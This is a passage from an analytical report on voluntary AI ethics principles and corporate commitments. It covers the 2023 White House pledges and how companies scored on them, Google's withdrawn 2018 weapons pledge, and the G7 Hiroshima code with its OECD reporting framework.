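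Transparency was the most common principle in the sample of Jobin and colleagues. Many documents called for developers or users of AI to disclose more. Depending on the document, this meant disclosing their use of AI, their source code, how they use data, the evidence for using AI at all, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, how much they invest in AI, or its possible effects. A company could publish its source code without telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

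The documents also differed on how to achieve transparency. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. This difference matters a lot to outsiders, because an audit lets someone other than the company examine the evidence, which a technical solution may not do.

Corrêa and colleagues quote two documents that fall under the same heading in their dataset. In its ethical framework, Tencent, a Chinese internet company, asks developers to explain decisions by AI systems "when appropriate" and to give users "sufficient information" about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. A well-written help page might satisfy that. In its guide, the accounting firm PwC wants people to be able to "look under the hood" at the models and "explore the data used to train them", and asks for explanations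 tailored to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers. Meeting those requests would take more than a help page, and many companies would refuse to open their training data to the public.

Documents differ in the same way on other themes. A policy paper by the Internet Society, an international non-profit, connects fairness with spreading benefits, or "socio-economic opportunities for all", whereas New Zealand's AI Forum says that AI systems should not "unjustly harm" people. Most documents hold developers accountable for their systems, but some extend accountability to users and even to algorithms. On privacy, Fjeld and colleagues contrast two texts that both count towards the 97% for that theme. A Chinese white paper of 2018 mentions using AI to obtain more information about people than they consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper says the public should learn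 enough about data collection to give real consent.

The measures these documents propose sometimes conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while giving people more control over their data could make such datasets harder to assemble. The documents seldom specify which principle should take priority or who should enforce the principles.

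### Can principles work without institutions?

AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Those are not very precise either, but they are respected in medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the medical principles depend on conditions that AI development lacks.

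Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. Medicine also has long-established professional norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient whose interests must come first. For example, when a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will repay, the bank wants to avoid losses, applicants want loans, and the developer wants the contract.

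A bank and a civil rights group can agree that a lending model should be "fair", but the bank may mean applying the same cut-off score to every applicant, while the group may mean similar approval rates for different ethnic groups. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises the argument that principles become more abstract as drafters try to accommodate more viewpoints, until the shared wording hides "fundamental normative and political tensions". Mittelstadt therefore warns against celebrating the consensus too early.

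The argument fits Abbott and colleagues' distinction between precision and delegation. Medicine has imprecise principles, but it also has institutions that can interpret them and discipline people who ignore them. Most AI principles are about as imprecise and have no such institutions, so more detailed wording would address only part of the problem.

A 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, described by Hagendorff, gives some reason to doubt that principles change behaviour on their own. The researchers presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with eleven decisions, on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others did not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups'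 answers to any question. Hagendorff concludes from this that such codes are almost completely ineffective. That seems too strong, because reading a document once before answering hypothetical questions is very different from working for years in a company that trains its staff on a code and promotes them for following it.

Hagendorff also makes the displacement argument that companies' guidelines discourage binding law by giving legislators the impression that self-governance is enough. He gives a plausible motive but does not identify a law that failed because of a guideline.

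Defenders of the principles can reply that people need a common vocabulary before they can negotiate anything more exact. *From What to How* (2019), published shortly before Mittelstadt's paper, compared five recent sets of principles and found an emerging consensus, which it called fragile because the sets had gaps and used slightly different terms. But it argued that designing AI systems jointly would be harder without the common framework, and it surveyed tools for putting principles into practice.

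*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) offers a more practical version of this reply. It accepts that the AI industry lacks proven methods for applying principles and that critics find the principles vague. But it proposes that a company's own auditors use its declared principles as criteria when they examine a system before release. If a company has promised to avoid unfair bias, for example, the auditors can work out how the system might be biased and look for evidence. Such audits could turn a vague principle into specific tests. However, outsiders would not necessarily see the results, so even if the company became more careful, it could remain just as hard for them to check.

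Nearly two-thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, when the first stage would have been under way, so finding only four practical ones does not refute the idea of a first stage. Codes written from 2023 onwards are a better test.

### Comparing texts by computer

Reading hundreds of documents by hand is slow, so researchers often use software to compare them. The simplest methods count words. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, found the most common four-word sequences in 137 descriptions of privacy, which helped them write one definition to cover them all.

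Word counts can also measure how similar two texts are, and three invented commitments show what may go wrong:

- A: "We will publish a summary of test results within 30 days of release."
- B: "We may publish a summary of test results where appropriate."
- C: "Every developer must disclose its main evaluation findings no later than one month after launch."

A and C require nearly the same act, while B requires nothing. A common measure, cosine similarity, takes a simple form if one only records which words each sentence contains:

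similarity = shared words / √(different words in the first × different words in the second)

A has 12 different words, B has 10, and they share 7, so their similarity is 7 / √120, or about 0.64. A and C share no words, so their similarity is 0. The method therefore rates A, an exact promise, as closer to B, an empty one, than to C, which promises something similar.

Topic models group words that tend to occur in the same documents. From a collection of AI codes, a topic model might group "consent", "personal" and "data", and estimate that one code is 60% about this topic and another 40%. The researcher usually chooses the number of topics beforehand and names them afterwards. This is useful for sorting a large collection by subject. But the standard models ignore word order and give words like "not" no special weight, so a promise to build military AI and a promise never to build it can get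 almost the same topic percentages.

Sentence embeddings deal better with synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a sentence, and sentences with related meanings tend to get similar lists. An embedding model would probably group A with C, as it should, but it would probably also put B close to A because both are about publishing test results. Researchers can't tell from the similarity score alone whether two codes share a duty or only a subject.

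Similar vocabulary can pass for agreement in large part because most words in a commitment describe its subject, and only a few determine what anyone has to do. Replacing "will" with "may", or a deadline with "where appropriate", changes the duty but leaves most of the sentence as it was. Drafters also borrow from earlier documents, so phrases can spread without any agreement about what they require.

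A researcher can instead give a language model the instructions that a human coder would receive and ask it to label each sentence. The model can take account of the word "may", a missing deadline or an exception three lines later. It can also be consistently wrong. If it treats every number as a sign of precision, it will label "our 300 safety engineers care deeply about this" as specific and make the same mistake across thousands of documents. A larger sample doesn't correct this, and neither does running the model twice, since it may repeat the same errors. Researchers still need people to code some of the texts so that they can compare the human labels with the model's.

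### Measuring specificity in climate reports

Research on company climate reports shows how to measure a text's specificity rather than its subject. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used ClimateBERT, a language model they had adapted to climate writing by training it on about two million paragraphs from news, research abstracts and company reports. They then trained it to classify text.

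They applied it to 14,584 annual reports that about 1,500 large companies published for the years 2010 to 2020. The model first picked out commitments and actions on climate change and then separated specific ones, with numbers that someone could measure, from non-specific ones. Each company's score for a year, its cheap talk index, is a simple ratio:

cheap talk index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

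A company with 40 commitments, 30 of them non-specific, scores 0.75. If it adds 20 more non-specific commitments, its score rises to 50/60, or 0.83. If it instead deletes 20 of the original 30, its score improves to 0.50, even though it has promised nothing new.

Bingler and colleagues report in an article for investors that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, while non-specific commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Commitments rose more sharply at banks and other financial companies, by more than 150%, and cheap talk there rose by more than 60%. A reader who counted only commitments would have concluded that companies were taking climate change more seriously.

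The study also tested whether joining a voluntary initiative was associated with more specific language. Companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which recommended what companies should report, scored about 0.03 to 0.04 higher on the index, meaning more cheap talk. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, had reached a similarly negative conclusion about the task force's supporters. Companies that investors had targeted through a campaign called Climate Action 100+ scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower. Companies that set targets verified by a third party showed no statistically significant difference. These are associations, and investors may have picked companies that were already changing, but the results are consistent with the view that outside pressure has more effect than voluntary pledges of support.

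It is less certain whether cheap talk predicts conduct. In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues conclude that companies with more cheap talk increase their emissions more. Their figures support this for 2017 to 2020, especially for total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers, but they found no significant relationship for 2010 to 2020 as a whole.

The slides also cite earlier research showing that companies adjust their wording when they know software will read it. If investors or regulators used an index like this one, companies might therefore put more numbers in their reports without making better promises.

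*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) describes how language models can capture the tone, specificity and ambition of climate disclosures, where older measures relied on a report's length or keyword frequency. Datla and colleagues similarly tagged rules for AI as testable or not, but the tags often differed from human judgments, which shows how hard the task is.

A cheap talk index for AI codes would have to differ from one for climate promises. Climate promises usually concern quantities, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, so it makes sense to look for numbers. In AI, some of the clearest promises are refusals. "We will not build weapons" contains no number, so a model that equates specificity with measurable targets might well classify it as cheap talk.

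### Google's list of excluded uses

Google made a promise of roughly this kind in 2018. It had been working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and dozens later resigned, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles.

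Google described the seven principles as "concrete standards", but most of them were as loose as others of the period. AI should "be socially beneficial", for example, and remain under "appropriate human direction and control". Below them came a separate list of four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
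- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies with a purpose that goes against generally accepted international law and human rights

In the list, Google committed not to design or deploy certain technologies, with no expiry date. Outsiders could check some items more easily than others. Under the ban on harmful technologies, Google could still proceed if Google itself judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on surveillance did not specify which norms applied. The ban on weapons was much firmer, and a contract to supply a missile's targeting system would plainly have broken it.

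Even that item had borderline cases. It covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Software that finds objects in drone footage might help save civilians or select targets, and the text doesn't settle whether the principles would have forbidden Project Maven. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. It gave no one the job of checking that it followed the principles, and CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that chief executive Sundar Pichai did not specify how the company would be held accountable. Secret contracts would have been hard for outsiders to discover, although the Maven protests suggest that employees might have raised the alarm.

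Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, soon after telling the EU it would drop its fact-checking commitments. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the change by comparing the page with screenshots of the earlier version. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the removal came weeks into Donald Trump's presidency, though the timing alone doesn't establish why Google acted.

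When reporters asked for comment, Google sent them *Responsible AI*, a blog post in which it argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. Google also said in the post that it consistently reviews its policies and updates them when necessary. It was free to change its promise. No other company had signed it and could object, and no law required Google to keep it or to give notice of a change.

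In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which are supposed to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The old list also used that last phrase, but in a prohibition. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the earlier commitment clear and bold and the new reference to human rights almost meaningless.

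A researcher who counted themes could easily have missed the difference. Both versions mention human oversight, international law and human rights, and the two passages on human rights would score as similar on a measure of shared vocabulary. Google has also continued to publish reports on how it follows its principles, and *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) discusses how the company applies them to its products and research. But a contract for a missile's targeting system, which the 2018 list would have ruled out, is now compatible with the principles if the oversight is "appropriate" by Google's own definition.

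## 2023: the White House commitments and how companies scored on them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House about how they would test, protect and describe their AI models. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

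Unlike most of the earlier principles, the 2023 White House commitments were pledges by named companies. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the short White House document that contains them, describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

### What the companies promised

Each commitment has a one-sentence heading followed by detail. The verbs in the headings vary in strength, from "publicly report" to "work toward". The table shows which elements of a testable commitment appear in each commitment's heading or detail. It omits the first element, who acts, because that is always the company.

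| Commitment | Opening words | Act | Cases | Threshold | Deadline | Judge and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack models to find their flaws (red-teaming) | "Commit to" | Partly | Yes | No | No | Some evidence, no judge |
| 2. Share information about risks | "Work toward" | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | "Invest in" | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
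| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | "Incent" | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | "Develop and deploy" | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 6. Report on models' abilities and limits | "Publicly report" | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Public reports, no judge |
| 7. Research risks to society | "Prioritize" | No | No | No | No | No |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | "Develop and deploy" | No | No | No | No | No |

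The details of the commitments are often firmer than their verbs. Spending any amount could count as "invest in", but the text below that phrase requires companies to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. The programme has to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, which is a threshold of sorts. A company could check this fairly easily, but outsiders can't because they don't know how it guards its other secrets.

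Commitment seven is much looser. Companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, and almost any large technology company could say it was already doing all four.

Where the firmer commitments mention particular models, they also cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2 in July 2023. The text doesn't settle whether "current" means July 2023 or the time of each new release. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover most leading models released since. If the frontier moves with each release, a company that always comes second has no duties under them. Wang and colleagues note that for the September signatories, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

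The other condition concerns watermarks, which are signals hidden in a sound or image to show where it came from. Companies promised to mark content from systems introduced after they developed their watermarking technology. The commitment sets no deadline for developing it, so a company still working on a watermark doesn't yet have to mark anything.

### From eight commitments to 30 questions

To score the companies, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each using a phrase from the text, and wrote a test for each one. A company gets one point if its own publications show that it passes the test and zero if they don't. A zero can mean that the company published something inadequate or that the researchers found nothing.

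The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They searched by hand and also used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for evidence on each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

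OpenAI's score for protecting model weights shows how this works:

| Indicator | What the researchers required | What they found | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practices | Controls that protect the weights specifically | Secure research environments, partly for protecting weights | 1 |
| Insider threats | A detection programme covering the company's models or AI services | No evidence | 0 |
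| Limits on access | Access to weights only for staff who need it | An internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights | 1 |

OpenAI gets two out of three points, or 67%, for this commitment. Its overall score is 25 out of 30 points, or 83%.

This formula gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. The White House text doesn't rank the commitments, so the weights reflect only how many separate phrases each one contained.

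### Who scored well

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

The reported average score differs between versions of the study. In the version published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Wang and colleagues give 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the main text. The longer version gives 52%, but the scores in its tables, which include a justification for every point, add up to 255 out of 480, or 53%.

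The six highest scorers were the six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership itself earned each of them two points for sharing information, which explains about 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, by 69% to 45%. The researchers suggest that the commitments suited the July group's businesses better, which is plausible, since frontier developers were the obvious companies to write them for.

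The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%, with eleven companies at zero. One of them was Palantir, which mainly sells software for using other companies' models. But in the company tables, Palantir gets all three points by default because the researchers didn't consider it a developer of frontier models. Counting those points raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The conference version gives both averages in different places.

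Rewards for reporting flaws came next, at 34%. This score is more surprising, because a company that wants outsiders to look for flaws has to tell them about the reward.

### Tests that the text did not contain

The commitments included no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own. They explain each choice and publish the evidence, so readers can see how much the results depend on those criteria.

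The low score for rewards is partly due to how the researchers split up the commitment. Companies promised to set up new rewards for finding flaws in AI systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". (A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw.) Either would have satisfied the text, but the researchers scored them as separate indicators. Google extended its existing programme to generative AI, apparently as it had promised, and got half marks. Eight of the sixteen companies did at least one of the two, so half kept the commitment as written.

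The test for empowering "trust and safety teams" required a company to name such a team and give it resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, so OpenAI got no point. A company could therefore fail partly because its team had a different name.

No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact". The researchers required a lasting programme that covered all four. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no point because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. Under a less literal reading of the requirement, OpenAI might well have got the point.

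Other tests were lenient. Companies had promised outside red-teaming for every major release of a new model covered by the commitments, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge in 2023. Nvidia's flagship in the study, Nemotron-4 340B, came out in 2024, so the event can't have tested it. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but didn't get the point because it hadn't described the work in enough detail.

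The researchers didn't apply every test consistently either. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, but got no point because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got the point for access controls, although the published explanation doesn't mention weights.

These choices push scores in both directions, so it's hard to tell whether 53% is too high or too low. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI is 21 indicators ahead of Apple, and no reasonable set of tests would close that gap. But it is only one indicator ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google, so a few different choices could change their order.

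The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They then question whether such broad commitments mean anything.

### Is silence a breach?

The main objection to the study is that a company can keep a promise, such as guarding its model weights, without telling anyone. On this view, the scores measure disclosure, and a zero doesn't show that a company broke the promise.

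Wang and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the commitments were public and that one of their three stated aims was to earn public trust, which companies can't do if nobody can check what they did. They also note that at least one company disclosed enough to pass each of the three tests on weights, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

The reply is a good argument that companies should disclose more, but a score of zero still doesn't mean that a company broke a commitment. The average is best read as the share of tests that outsiders could confirm companies had passed.

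The objection is weaker for the sixth commitment, because it is a promise to publish, and failing to publish can break it. The same is true of the first commitment, which required companies to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures, although Wang and colleagues treat the sixth as the only one that required disclosure.

The company tables add up to 72 of 112 possible points on public reporting, or 64%. Fifteen companies listed uses they considered inappropriate, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' criteria, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to do both. However, the commitments let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and may not have covered some models. The researchers also required evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with chemical weapons,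 so Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia failed despite publishing other safety results. Even so, the missing reports, which were the ones most likely to embarrass the companies, are the study's best evidence that companies broke promises.

A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. The study did not compare signatories with companies that had not signed, as King and Lenox did for chemicals, or measure what signatories were doing before they signed. Some of the work that earned points is older than the commitments. Meta got two points for projects documented in 2022, one on climate change and one on teaching AI, and Salesforce's point for protecting children was based on a 2019 source.

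### What companies told the Brennan Center

On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask what each had done under each numbered commitment. It planned to publish a review in February 2025 that would also cover a 2024 accord on AI and elections. Amazon (2025), Google, Inflection and Palantir replied about the White House commitments, while Microsoft replied only about the election accord.

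The Brennan Center told the companies that it would judge fulfilment from their written responses. This partly answers the objection about silence, since a company could describe work it had never published, but it also means relying on the company's word.

Inflection shows both effects. Wang and colleagues gave it zero out of three for protecting its model weights because they found only that it restricted access to data and code. Inflection told the Brennan Center, without offering proof, that it encrypted its weights and let only authorised staff handle them, after extra background checks. If that is true, it probably deserved two points, which would raise its overall score from 37% to 43%.

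The same email suggests that Inflection had done less on other commitments. A year and a half after promising to use independent experts, the company said it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models. That is hard to reconcile with its 2023 mention of commissioning outside experts. Inflection also had no formal watermarking system, although the researchers had given it full marks for watermarking by default because its flagship model produced only text.

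Google's reply was much longer and went through all eight commitments. On model weights, Google wrote that it stored its models on its own infrastructure, where it could apply its security framework, and then described industry projects on cybersecurity. It didn't say who could open the weight files or whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, which were the commitment's two most specific requirements. On sharing information with governments, it cited tools and resources it had contributed to public research projects. Wang and colleagues would not have counted those, because they gave credit only for sharing information about risks that was not already public.

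Both readings fit the commitment's heading, which commits companies only to "work toward" sharing information. Such loose wording lets companies that assess themselves choose an interpretation they already satisfy. Meta similarly claimed to have kept this commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers disagreed.

### Companies that the commitments hardly fitted

Palantir told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments were designed for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on, and that developing such models was not its main business. It said it had "limited exposure" on protecting model weights. For red-teaming, it described the tools it offers for testing systems that use other companies' models.

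Wang and colleagues agree that giving all sixteen companies nearly the same commitments was a mistake. They recommend separate commitments for each company or for each role in the industry. A 2024 set of White House pledges to combat sexual images created or shared without consent partly did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms.

The study awarded points where a commitment didn't apply. Eight companies had flagship models that produced neither sound nor images, and each got all four points for watermarking. This is the main reason watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%. Among companies whose models did produce sound or images, the average was about 84%.

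The company tables contain 36 of these default points, including Palantir's three for model weights and one for Amazon. Leaving out the questions that didn't apply would have been fairer and would have lowered the overall result from 53% to 49%. Palantir would have dropped from 47% in the tables to 30%, and Scale AI from 37% to 27%. So the default points favoured the companies that the commitments fitted worst, at least on those questions.

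For other companies, the poor fit lowered their scores. Scale AI got zero for protecting weights, although the researchers were scoring Donovan, its system for military and intelligence planning, and it's not obvious why Palantir deserved an exemption and Scale AI didn't. Stability AI also got zero, although it publishes model weights for anyone to use and the commitment protects them only until their release.

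### After the change of administration

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, and his administration rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that nobody formally undid the companies' commitments. No company had to renew them.

Google, Inflection and Palantir answered the Brennan Center in the days before the inauguration. Amazon answered on 28 January that it continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments". It mentioned red-teaming, work with other companies and watermarks for its image and video models. It described protections for customers' data, but not how it guarded its own model weights.

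Amazon's statement is some evidence that a signatory still considered the pledges worth affirming under a president who had not asked for them. But it comes from one company, it replied to a request made before the inauguration, and continuing work already under way required little of Amazon.

The commitments also have no clear end point. The companies intended them to last until regulation replaced them, but the text doesn't specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that a European or state law has already released it, and the commitments gave no one the authority to decide whether it has.

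## 2023 to 2026: the G7 code of conduct and companies' reports on themselves

Three months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which covers much the same subjects. No company had to sign the code, but the governments called on developers to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

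The G7 also promised to develop ways of monitoring the code. Since 2025, companies that volunteer have published answers to a common set of questions about how they follow it. The code is therefore a good test of whether public reporting makes a loosely worded text checkable.

### Eleven actions and their qualifiers

The code lists eleven actions. Developers should:

1. assess and reduce risks before and after release
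2. deal with flaws and misuse after release
3. report publicly on what their systems can and can't do
4. share information about risks and incidents
5. publish their policies for managing risk
6. protect their models from theft
7. mark AI-generated content
8. research the risks of AI
9. use AI on problems such as climate change
10. support technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property

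The word "appropriate" occurs more than 30 times in the G7 code's eight pages, and it appears in every action except the ninth. Under the first action, for example, developers should take "appropriate measures" against risks and pay attention, "as appropriate", to a list of dangers that includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A company that tests for none of these could say it didn't consider them relevant to its products.

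Developers should also follow all eleven actions in a way that is "commensurate to the risks". Since each developer assesses its own risks, it largely decides how much the code requires of it. The stated aim of testing is to keep systems from posing "unreasonable risks", but the G7 let developers decide which risks are reasonable.

Some passages are firmer. Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, and outsiders can easily check whether a report exists. It is harder to judge whether the report is good enough, because the code requires only "meaningful information" and lists specific contents, such as red-teaming results, as examples. The code also sets no deadlines.

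### What the G7 took from the White House

Inflection AI, one of the original signatories of the White House's July commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments. The two texts support this. In nearly identical terms, both require a programme to detect insider threats and say that a watermark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user.

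Other passages became weaker. White House signatories promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it, but the G7 code mentions "limited access" without specifying who should have it. The signatories also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under the G7 code, organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example," making such reports easier through bounties, contests or prizes, so a company could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it.

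The G7 code is broader in other respects. It covers copyright, technical standards and the quality of training data, and the governments addressed it to universities and public bodies as well as companies.

### The OECD's questionnaire

In March 2024 G7 ministers committed to creating a monitoring mechanism with the OECD's help. That summer the OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in ten countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD opened the final version in February 2025.

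The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Most are open-ended questions, such as how a company classifies risks or how testing affects what it does next. Only one has a yes-or-no field. Many questions repeat the code's qualifiers, so a company can describe how it shares information "as appropriate" without explaining when it considers sharing appropriate.

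Some questions do elicit information that outsiders could seldom see. For instance, the OECD asks every company whether it has an insider threat programme and how it restricts access to model weights. Wang and colleagues had found little public evidence on either when they scored the White House commitments. A company that answers these questions makes a public statement about its practices, even if outsiders can't confirm it.

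Organisations can take part if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a related intergovernmental group) or has adopted the OECD's AI principles. They confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation submitting a report is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list of participants for giving false information or acting contrary to its report, but under the rules nobody is responsible for looking for such cases.

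It is also unclear who reads the reports. The intended readers include business customers, researchers, policymakers and other developers. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 people in the AI field. About half knew of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework, but not in any detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels on related topics, so awareness is probably lower elsewhere.

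### The first 25 reports

By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and nine Japanese companies had submitted one, but Meta and xAI had not. No Chinese developer took part, but China did not meet the eligibility conditions.

The reports varied widely in detail. Bogen and colleagues' table of the first 24 lists 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 14 for Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and 10 for Anthropic. Length is a crude measure of detail, since a company can fill pages with promotion. But Microsoft wrote six times as much as Anthropic in answer to the same questions, which suggests that the two companies understood the task differently.

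In their reports, thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote as developers and six as users of other companies' AI, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analyses the first 20 reports. According to its summary, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology companies had more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical marks. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public can't usually read.

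These findings are useful as a description of what companies wrote. When the OECD (2025) released the analysis, it went further and announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". Its evidence for this claim about conduct was the companies' own statements, which it had not verified.

Bogen and colleagues were more cautious. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. The study is far from hostile to the framework, which it considers a significant advance. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose reports it covers, are donors to Brookings.)

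### Two answers to the same question

The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it in April 2025.

OpenAI explained in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it rates its models' dangerous capabilities. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI also classifies risks as acceptable, in need of reduction or unacceptable, and lists eight areas it watches, from help with chemical attacks to unfair treatment of different groups.

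If OpenAI rated a model "High" and released it with no safeguards, it would clearly have departed from the process this answer describes. But the answer does not define "High", give the "defined risk thresholds" it mentions, or explain when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so a reader could not use it to show that a "High" model's safeguards were too weak.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question by directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, part of its website. It answers the next question, on how the company finds and evaluates risks, the same way.

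Anthropic didn't necessarily disclose less than OpenAI, because the Transparency Hub may well contain a better answer than OpenAI's. Keeping one detailed page is also a sensible way to deal with several overlapping codes. By July 2026 that page, *Voluntary Commitments*, matched Anthropic's practices to the G7 code, the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit and other pledges. But Anthropic can edit the page at any time, so someone who reads the 2025 report today can't tell from it what the company's answer was in 2025. That makes it hard to judge whether Anthropic has changed its practices or only its description of them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put their answers in the report itself, even if that means copying text from elsewhere.

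OpenAI's report has this problem too. When asked whether it uses independent outside experts, OpenAI referred readers to an earlier answer, which contains some of the most specific information in its report. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them. Because the question was open-ended, OpenAI could choose that example and did not have to give the same figures for its other models, which would have let readers see whether GPT-4o was typical.

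### A more structured form in 2026

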